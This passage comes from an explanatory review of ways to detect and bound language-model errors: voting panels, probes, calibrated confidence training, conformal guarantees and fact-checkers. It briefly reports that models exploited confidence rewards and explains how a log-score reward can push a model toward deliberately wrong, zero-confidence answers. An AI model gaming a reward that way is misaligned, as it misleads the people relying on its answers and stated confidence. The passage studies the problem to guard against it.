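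Whether a vote appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Liu mainly compares a panel of different models with repeated samples from one model. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 among the repeated samples and 0.47 among models from different families. Manrique and colleagues instead compare the vote with the best of 15 very unequal models. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. A panel is therefore most likely to help when its members are similarly accurate and tend to fail on different questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were modest. The reduction was 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version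 of MMLU, and 0.2 on TruthfulQA.

Even when models all agree, their accuracy can vary widely between benchmarks. When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Liu needed the answer keys to calculate these percentages.

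## Predicting correctness from labelled answers

Liu needed answer keys to measure how often unanimous models were right. Researchers can also use answer keys earlier, to mark a set of answers right or wrong and train a program on them to predict whether new answers are right.

### Why false examples matter

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied what a detector of false outputs can learn from different kinds of examples. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by its true statements. One is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every one eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list, and whether the language model would ever output it. After each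 example, it guesses whether the model produces any false statements. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on.

They prove that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm can identify the real world from the same examples. That task, called language identification, is impossible for most lists of worlds. In one direction, the proof is simple, since an algorithm that has identified the real world can check the model's outputs against it. For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The examples rule out every world in which any of them is false. They can't rule out a world that contains all the true statements and some false ones, but the detector can, when given that world's statements as a model's output.

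Suppose a television series has either a finite number of episodes or infinitely many, and a model claims that every episode number exists. The detector sees true statements such as "there is an episode 7". If the examples keep repeating episodes 1 to 100, the detector must eventually report that some of the model's claims are false, because the series may have ended there. But if the series is endless, the examples could repeat in the same way after each new episode until the detector reports an error, so it would be wrong infinitely often.

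Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number, and state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the number, but it does not affect the theorem.

The difficulty disappears if the examples also include false statements, marked as false. The detector then only has to check whether the model outputs any of them. If the series ended after 100 episodes, the claim that there is an episode 101 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector can identify a model that outputs it. This works for every list of worlds.

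A detector that succeeds in the limit is still far from a usable test. The proof assumes that every possible statement eventually receives a correct label, however long that takes, and the user never learns when the guesses have become reliable. The detector also tests the model as a whole, so it may show that the model produces at least one falsehood without showing whether a particular answer is true. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a practical detector would need and what happens when some labels are wrong.

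### How a probe works

The detector in the proof only looks up statements that already have labels. A probe has the harder job of predicting whether an unlabelled answer is correct. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They collect questions and answers.
2. They label each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. They run the language model on each question and answer and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They often use a single layer and the last token of the answer.
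4. They fit a classifier, usually logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z).
5. They test the probe on new questions and, in a stricter test, on new subjects.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 2 and −1, though real models have thousands per layer. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant is −0.1, then z = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and the probe estimates a 73% chance that the answer is right.

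*The Confidence Manifold* trained probes of this kind on TruthfulQA for 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On new questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, although an appendix gives 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy was close to chance on the same dataset. The probes also needed few labels. A simplified version for Qwen2 7B, which checks whether an answer's activations are closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones, reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labels and 0.91 with 400.

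However, the answers came from the dataset, and the models only read them. The experiment shows that a model's activations differ between reading right and wrong answers to questions like the one about Australia's capital, but not that a probe would detect the error when the model itself writes "Sydney".

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested detectors on answers that the models had written. The 17 datasets included summaries, mathematics and computer code as well as ordinary questions. On the question-answering datasets, a standard probe called SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the model, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy with five samples. The probe also needs only one answer per question. But the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same dataset, which is the easiest case for a probe.

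### What happens when the questions change

The trained classifier in the *Nature* study did worse than semantic entropy, especially when its training data came from another dataset. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that most errors are probably confabulations, because a classifier can in principle detect errors that a model repeats, yet theirs still did worse. That inference requires a good classifier, and theirs may have been weak because it used the model's final layer. Later studies got better results from middle layers.

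One of these is by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes on data that differed more and more from the test questions. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B with SAPLMA on a middle layer. The two tasks were question answering and summarisation:

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
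| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability for its answer only when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. For long answers, the probe was close to chance on every new dataset. These results depend partly on how the researchers judged correctness. When they used a language model instead of an automatic consistency score, the ratios on new datasets rose to between 0.31 and 0.55 for short answers and between 0.08 and 0.14 for long ones.

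The TruthfulQA probes had the same problem. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets, excluding the test dataset, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. It barely helped the three older GPT-2 models, which stayed at 0.56 or below.

Stacey and colleagues found that probes still worked well when they trained a new one for each dataset. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the pattern that indicated correctness differed between datasets. Users can avoid much of the loss in performance by training a new probe on labelled answers to their own questions, but only if they can predict what kinds of questions they will ask.

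Tomov and colleagues obtained concordances of only 0.56 to 0.65 with probes on their two datasets of questions with several right answers. But they trained these probes to predict the KL term, which can be high even for a model that is always right. Right-or-wrong labels would be a more suitable target, since they could mark heat, fuel and oxygen all as correct.

### Training a probe to predict entropy

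Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe without correctness labels. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, calculated the semantic entropy and classified it as high or low. The probe learned to predict this classification from the activations for a single answer. Once trained, it needs no further sampling, which removes most of the computation that semantic entropy requires.

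The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, even before the model had written its answer. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B background passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too.

Entropy probes also transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, where they were 2.2 to 10.5 percentage points better at detecting wrong answers. On familiar tasks, the two kinds were within 3 points of each other. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn shortcuts, such as recognising subjects the model usually gets right.

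The disadvantage is that the probe learns to predict entropy, which can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. Ten identical samples get the training label "low entropy" whether they name G12C or G12D. The more accurately the probe predicts entropy, the closer its scores for the two answers will be. It may still flag some unanimous errors, because an unfamiliar question can produce activations like those of questions on which the answers vary. This is less likely for a misconception that the model has learned as firmly as a fact. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers, while those trained on correctness labels succeeded.

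### Does a probe detect truth?

A logistic regression probe estimates the probability that labellers would mark an answer correct, given the language model's activations. If the labellers believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, a perfectly trained probe will give "Sydney" a high score. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers. This limits the effect of GPT-4o-mini's own factual errors, but any labelling mistakes would still affect both the probe's training and its evaluation.

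A probe can also rely on something that only correlates with correctness, which may include the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once the researcher had accounted for difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question. A probe that only detects difficult questions can help a user decide when to be careful, but it would give G12C and G12D the same score because both answer the same question.

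TruthfulQA reduces this problem because each question comes with both right and wrong answers. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, while the full probe still reached 0.93 on new questions with reworded answers, so length and exact wording are unlikely to explain its performance. The probe could still be detecting a broader feature, such as whether an answer sounds like a popular belief, which would work well on TruthfulQA but might be useless elsewhere.

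The results on HaluEval, another set of questions and answers, are hard to reconcile with a single general signal of truth. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 there, so they tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Probes retrained on HaluEval had an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher. The two sets of weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the success of training on several datasets suggests that some of the signal is shared.

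Shifting Qwen2 7B's activations along the probe's direction as it answered TruthfulQA questions changed its error rate, which ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Random shifts had almost no effect. The direction therefore influences the answers, but this doesn't prove that it represents truth. A shift that made the model more sceptical of popular beliefs could also reduce errors on TruthfulQA.

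Whatever a probe detects, its score for an answer stays the same when the facts change, until someone updates the labels and retrains it.

### Asking the model with marked examples

Labelled answers can also go into the prompt for P(True), a method in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt contains a few examples, each with a question, a proposed answer, some alternatives sampled from the model and a label showing whether the proposed answer is right. The model then judges its own answer to a new question.

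A change of subject appears to affect this method less than it affects a probe. Kossen and colleagues found that its performance usually didn't change when the examples came from a different task. In the *Nature* study, it also seemed to improve with model size. In OpenHalDet, a similar self-evaluation averaged 0.68 to 0.77 on question answering, better than semantic entropy but mostly worse than the SAPLMA probe. On a set of multilingual reading questions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

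A few labelled examples can show the model how to judge an answer, but they don't correct the misconceptions it has learned about other questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. This requires a reward scheme in which the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so a guess gets the same expected reward with a stated confidence of 99% as with 50%.

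A proper scoring rule removes this flaw. It assigns a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − C)², where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer is right with probability p, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. A stated confidence of 1 raises it to 0.30, and 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

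*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this penalty from the usual reward, so the model receives C − (q − C)². With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore has no incentive to choose an answer that is certain to be wrong, even though stating zero confidence in it would avoid any penalty.

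Some proper scoring rules lack this advantage. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer with p = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models also exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

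Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

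| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward and a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% with the ordinary reward to 62.1%. On new datasets it gave the best calibration of the methods tested, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points, seven times as large as on HotpotQA. A stated confidence of 90% is therefore much harder to interpret on an unfamiliar subject.

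Developers can also train on the Brier score directly instead of using it as a reward. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probabilities that a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100. For models that choose from a fixed set of options, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right option is known, direct training reaches the same optimum as the reward without the noise of sampling. *SanSi* (2026) found that a Brier-type reward gave a slightly lower calibration error than a standard supervised loss (0.129 compared with 0.149) on tasks close to those in training.

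Even perfectly calibrated confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model can't tell them apart. On the MedQA questions described earlier, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong. If a model couldn't distinguish these from the correct ones, training with the Brier score would teach it to state about 87% confidence in every unanimous answer. That would be accurate on average and far better than claiming certainty, but the wrong answers would still get the same confidence as the right ones.

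## What a statistical guarantee covers

Even when a model is trained to give accurate confidence estimates, they can be far off on new subjects, and a user without labelled answers can't tell by how much. Some methods instead give a bound, such as a guarantee that the right answer will be among those shown at least 90% of the time. The best known is conformal prediction, which can turn any score into such a bound but needs labelled questions and an assumption about how they relate to new ones.

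### From labelled questions to an answer set

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer. For a coverage of 90%, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known right answers, none of which played a part in designing the score.
2. Score the right answer to each question, with higher scores for answers the model supports less. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
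3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. In the Sotorasib example, the scores are 0.4 for G12C, 0.7 for G12D and 0.9 for the other protein, so the set contains G12C and G12D.

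The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool ensures this. The score of the right answer to the new question is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer.

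This proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the score. Even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the sets would contain about 90% of all candidates. The score can come from token probabilities, agreement among samples or, as in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe.

A set with only one answer doesn't show that the answer is right. The model might give G12D a probability of 0.97 when another answer is correct. The set would then contain only G12D, and the question would be one of the 10% that the guarantee allows the method to miss.

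### When the right answer is never sampled

An open question has too many possible answers to score each one, as a method can for multiple choice. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds the set of answers from samples. The method draws one answer at a time and discards it if it is too similar to an earlier one or too improbable. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Labelled data determine all three thresholds.

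"Conformal Language Modeling" tested its method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia, with at most 20 samples per question. The average error rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, scores based on the model's probabilities produced answer sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples. But the guarantee depends on what counts as an acceptable answer. A news summary was acceptable if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.35, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary, not whether the summary is true.

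Quach and colleagues use a simple case to show how many samples such a set needs. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, a 90% chance of at least one right answer takes 4 samples when p is 0.5, 22 when p is 0.1 and 230 when p is 0.01. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, no number of samples is enough.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, show how users can calculate this limit in advance. They count the calibration questions for which no sample is right and divide by one more than the total number of calibration questions. If 20 of 99 questions have no right sample, the limit is 20% error, so 90% coverage, which permits only 10% error, cannot be guaranteed. In tests of five models on six datasets, coverage usually missed the target when the permitted error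 was below this limit and met it otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered the limit, but by progressively smaller amounts.

The limit can be severe. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from three models with a target of 90% coverage. The table gives the range across the models for three sets of factual questions:

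| Question set | Coverage | Average number of answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68–81% | 1.7–2.3 |
| PopQA | 37–53% | 1.7–3.6 |
| SimpleQA | 21–37% | 1.7–2.3 |

In every case, coverage equalled the share of questions for which at least one sample matched the reference answer, so larger sets could not have raised coverage. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, produced a matching sample for only 36.6% of the SimpleQA questions.

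Azizi also tested a detector that adds a label meaning "the right answer may be missing". If the label counts as correct whenever no sample matches the right answer, average coverage rises to 92%. But the detector labeled 46% of questions, and the label was correct only 57% of the time.

### Certifying the error rate of accepted answers

Many users want a single answer, or none if the system's confidence is too low. In selective answering, the system gives an answer only if the answer's score passes a threshold. To certify the error rate of these answers, an evaluator fixes the threshold in advance, applies it to labelled questions and counts the errors among the accepted answers.

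Suppose that the rule accepts an answer only when all ten samples agree, and that none of the calibration answers it accepts is wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n accepted answers without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 accepted answers without an error are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. One error raises the requirement to 473 answers, and two raise it to 628. A 5% limit requires only 59 answers without an error.

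Only accepted answers need labels, but the system must answer more questions than it accepts. On MedQA, where 59% of questions had unanimous answers, it would take about 507 questions to get 299 accepted answers. At the error rate measured there, about 40 of the 299 would be wrong, and the same calculation would certify only that the error rate is at most about 17%.

Choosing among several thresholds tested on the same data also requires a correction, because one of them may look good by luck. A simple correction for ten thresholds is to test each at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the number of error-free answers required from 299 to 528.

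*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses conformal methods to decide when not to answer. The model judges how similar its own samples are, and the system declines to answer if the resulting confidence is below a threshold. According to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), the method uses labelled data to set this threshold so that the hallucination rate stays below a chosen limit. The rate stayed within the limit on several question-answering datasets. On one with long responses, the method declined less often than methods based on token probabilities, and on TriviaQA it performed about the same.

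This limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If at most 5% of all questions may get a wrong answer and the system answers only 20% of them, up to 25% of the answers it gives can be wrong. The calculation with 299 answers avoids this problem because it counts only accepted answers.

### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so rejecting all of it would discard the true ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove only the doubtful claims. They use GPT-4 to split an answer into claims and score each claim by how many of five further samples contain it. For each labelled calibration answer, they find the lowest score threshold that leaves only true claims. They then sort these thresholds and use the one at the position given by conformal prediction.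 With probability 90%, or another chosen level, all the claims left in a new answer are true.

In one example, GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a historian, a member of the National Liberal Party and an opponent of Russian policies. Filtering removed these claims and left only that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for Google queries and from 75% to 95% for mathematics, while keeping most of the claims. But because there were so few questions, the results varied by a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points depending on the choice of calibration data.

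Confident errors can make this method useless without breaking its guarantee. If a false claim appears in all five samples, any threshold that removes it also removes every other claim. Suppose this happens in 10 of 99 calibration answers and the target is 90%. The 90th smallest threshold is then above every possible score, so the method deletes every claim from every new answer. These empty answers satisfy the guarantee because they contain no false claims.

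*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that empty answers were a problem at high factuality targets, even when the models had reference texts. It proposes reporting the share of answers that still contain a claim, and measuring factuality only for those answers.

Removing a step from a mathematical argument can also leave a later step without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining steps to form a coherent argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method requires information about which steps depend on which, and that may not be available.

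### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee no longer applies if new questions come from a different pool or the facts change after calibration. Changing the model's settings can also invalidate it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, and the set keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.15, so it includes the right answer. If an engineer then lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.06 and the set excludes it.

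In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect for eight small models, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. In one test on MMLU-Pro, they fixed the model's settings and varied those used for calibration. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the two matched and 63.9% when they didn't, and the worst mismatch gave 50.8%. Other mismatches had little effect or made coverage too high. Calibrating separately for each possible setting and using the largest threshold restores the guarantee, but makes the sets larger.

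Claim removal is also sensitive to differences between the calibration data and the claims it is applied to. When Chen and colleagues calibrated it with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from Qwen3 4B, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data corrected this but left many more answers empty.

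Some guarantees need stronger assumptions than exchangeability. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step of an answer. It compares these entropies with those from answers labelled correct, and proves that both false alarms and missed errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not strictly true, and that entropies are higher on average in wrong answers. If a model has learned a misconception as firmly as a fact, the averages may be the same, and the proof then gives no limit on missed errors.

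### A guarantee about the average question

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average error rate across many answers, not the probability that a particular answer is wrong. A certified error rate of 5% means that at most 5% of accepted answers to questions like the calibration questions are wrong. At 95% confidence, about one certificate in 20 could itself be wrong because its calibration sample happened to make the error rate look lower than it is.

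All the errors that a statistical guarantee permits can be confident ones. If the system accepts only unanimous answers, every error it accepts is one that all the samples repeat. Imaginary system A from the AUROC comparison accepts 750 answers with zero entropy, and 100 of them are wrong. A certificate that at most 15% of its accepted answers are wrong would be true, but asking the model again would expose few of those 100 errors.

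The errors that a certificate allows can be concentrated in one subject. Suppose a hospital uses a system with a certified error rate of 5%. Of 1,000 accepted answers, the 50 about drug doses for newborns are all wrong, and the other 950 are right. The overall error rate is 5%, so the certificate is correct, but a doctor who relies on it for newborn doses will get a wrong answer every time.

Hu and Su (2026) measured uneven coverage in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. They combined four models' answers to science questions and TruthfulQA, and calibrated the sets for 90% coverage. Coverage was 90% overall, but only 13% for the tenth of questions whose right answers had the lowest probabilities. This is largely because the threshold excludes right answers with unusually low probabilities. A user can't identify these questions in advance without knowing the right answers.

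A guarantee for each individual question would be better, but no useful one exists without assumptions about how questions and answers are related. Hu and Su credit Barber and colleagues (2021) with formalising this limit. Suppose questions are so varied that a new one almost never appears in the calibration data, and the method returns a set of answers for it. If the right answer were outside that set, the calibration data would look the same and the method would return the same set, which would now be wrong. To guarantee 90% coverage for each question whatever the facts are, the method would have to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time.

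Guarantees for groups of questions are possible because the calibration data can include many examples from each group. The hospital could certify answers about newborns separately. But a 1% limit for each of 20 specialties would require at least 20 × 299 = 5,980 labelled answers, and each certificate would still apply only to the average within its specialty.

### Comparing scores by the size of their answer sets

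*Position* recommends conformal prediction for another purpose, comparing uncertainty scores. Researchers would calibrate each score to the same coverage and prefer the one that produces the smallest sets. If a score gives high confidence to wrong answers, its sets must include more candidates to reach the right ones. *Position* predicts that confident errors will cause a "Set Size Explosion", making the sets too large to be useful.

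The proposal uses labelled answers, so consistency alone can't produce a good result. Experiments by Li and colleagues support the basic idea. When they changed the components of their score, coverage stayed about the same but the sets changed noticeably in size.

But confident errors affect the size of the sets only if there are enough of them. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the nine largest scores can rise to any value without changing the 90th smallest, even though those nine questions could include the most dangerous errors. A right answer that narrowly misses the set therefore counts the same in the comparison as one to which the model gives no probability.

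Sets built from samples stay small even when confident errors are more common than the permitted error rate. On SimpleQA, the models produced few distinct answers, so Azizi's sets contained only about two on average, and at least 63% of the sets missed the right answer. Comparing scores by set size is therefore fair only when the scores reach the same coverage. Azizi compared several scores and found none clearly best, and some of the coverage levels in the comparison were unattainable. A simple score based on agreement often gave the smallest sets, but its coverage was up to 6.5 percentage points lower.

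The comparison works better for multiple-choice questions, where every option has a score and a set can always grow until it contains the right answer.

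## Checking an answer against outside evidence

A hospital that knows its system's error rate still can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the errors. To find out, someone has to compare that answer with the facts, or with something that depends on them. When the town in the earlier example changed mayors, the model stayed the same, but the town's website showed the new name. A check against the website can therefore reject an answer that it accepted two days earlier. Such a check is a verifier, because its evidence comes from outside the model. The main kinds are document searches, program tests and machine-checked proofs.

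### Splitting, searching and judging

Most automatic fact-checkers follow three steps, which *ElementCheck* (2026) calls "Decompose-Retrieve-Verify". Suppose a model writes, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, and US regulators approved it in 2021."

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own: "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" and "US regulators approved Sotorasib in 2021".
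2. A search program looks for passages about each claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection of documents.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

The judge should reject the first claim and accept the second.

Splitting a simple text into claims causes few errors. Two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misrepresented the answer, and 13 others needed the surrounding text to make sense. Longer texts with claims that depend on each other are harder to split, according to *ElementCheck*.

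Splitting an answer badly can hide an error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that judges sometimes accept a compound claim on evidence for only part of it. If the Sotorasib sentence were left whole, a judge might accept it because a source confirms the approval date. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims also affects the score. An answer with three true claims and one false one scores 75%, but only 50% if the splitter combines the three true claims into one. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes conflicting results on whether splitting improves fact-checking.

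Finding the right evidence is much harder. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. The search programs drew on 30.3 million passages, mostly from research papers and textbooks. A useful passage had to match the claim's subject and patient group, come from a trustworthy study, directly confirm or contradict the claim, and contain enough context. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search program met all these conditions, compared with 2% for a widely used program designed for medicine.

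The best judge, GPT-5.4, reasoned correctly about the passages 89% of the time. Yet when the researchers combined it with the best search program, the system found only 25.6% of the errors that the clinicians had marked. A judge can reason correctly about a passage and still miss an error if the passage doesn't address the claim. For example, if the claim gives a wrong dose for pregnancy and the passage is about adults in general, the judge may correctly conclude that the passage doesn't contradict the claim.

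Counting every claim without clear support as an error raised the share of errors found to 55.8%, but fewer than half of the warnings were right. Searching the web instead of the fixed collection lowered detection to between 15.1% and 17.4%. The same system did much better on SciFact, a set of scientific claims written by experts, where it found 81.4% of the false claims. The collection contained most of the relevant evidence for SciFact, so the system could retrieve it.

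### How a fact-checker can repeat the error

SAFE, a checker from 2024, splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each and judges them from the short snippets in the results. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, compared it with newer checkers that read whole documents. They used 621 claims from long research reports written by AI, some of which they had altered to contain errors:

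| Checker | Verdicts that were right | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims, often because no single snippet confirmed them. GPT-Researcher tended to make the opposite error, accepting a claim when it found documents on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval reduced both kinds of error by using detailed follow-up questions to examine each document.

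Even for the best checker, 12% of the accepted claims were unsupported. This figure depends on how many of the claims being checked are unsupported. The results imply that the GPT-5 version accepted about 90% of supported claims and roughly 20% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if only 5% of the claims checked were unsupported, about 1% of the claims it accepted would be unsupported.

A checker can also accept a false claim because its source is wrong. If a web page gives Sydney as Australia's capital, even a perfect judge will find that the page supports that claim. Ten pages that copied the mistake from each other provide no more evidence than one. An out-of-date page about the town would list the old mayor, matching the model's answer. Huang, Dai and colleagues found false statements even on authoritative health websites.

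*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions using Reddit comments. Two automatic judges checked the same 2,000 claims against those comments. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. Even if the judges had agreed on every claim, a supported claim could still be false because the comments themselves can be wrong.

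*Position* describes using one language model to grade another as circular reasoning, and recommends checking individual claims against outside sources. The checkers described here also use language models to split answers into claims and judge the evidence, but the model judging the evidence has the advantage of reading a document that can contradict what it has learned. If it relies on what it has learned instead of the document, it may share the misconception that produced the answer.

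Human judges make mistakes too. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, including some for which the correct verdict was already known. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after several rounds of reviewing evidence and arguments from increasingly capable AI checkers. Labeling errors also make checkers harder to evaluate. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that at least 9.1% of the examples it collected from fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

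### What program tests establish

A tester can check a program without interpreting a document, by running it on an input and comparing the output with the correct result. If they match, the program works for that input, however the model wrote it.

Passing a test doesn't show that a program works for other inputs. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing all 199 of them would not reveal the error. It fails for 2100, which is not a leap year. If the tests are a random sample of the inputs users will enter, the earlier arithmetic for certifying error rates applies, but a program can still fail on a rare and important input.

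A test's expected results may also come from the model being checked. A model that treats 2100 as a leap year may write both a faulty program and a test that requires the faulty output. The program then passes, which shows only that the program and the test are consistent with each other.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

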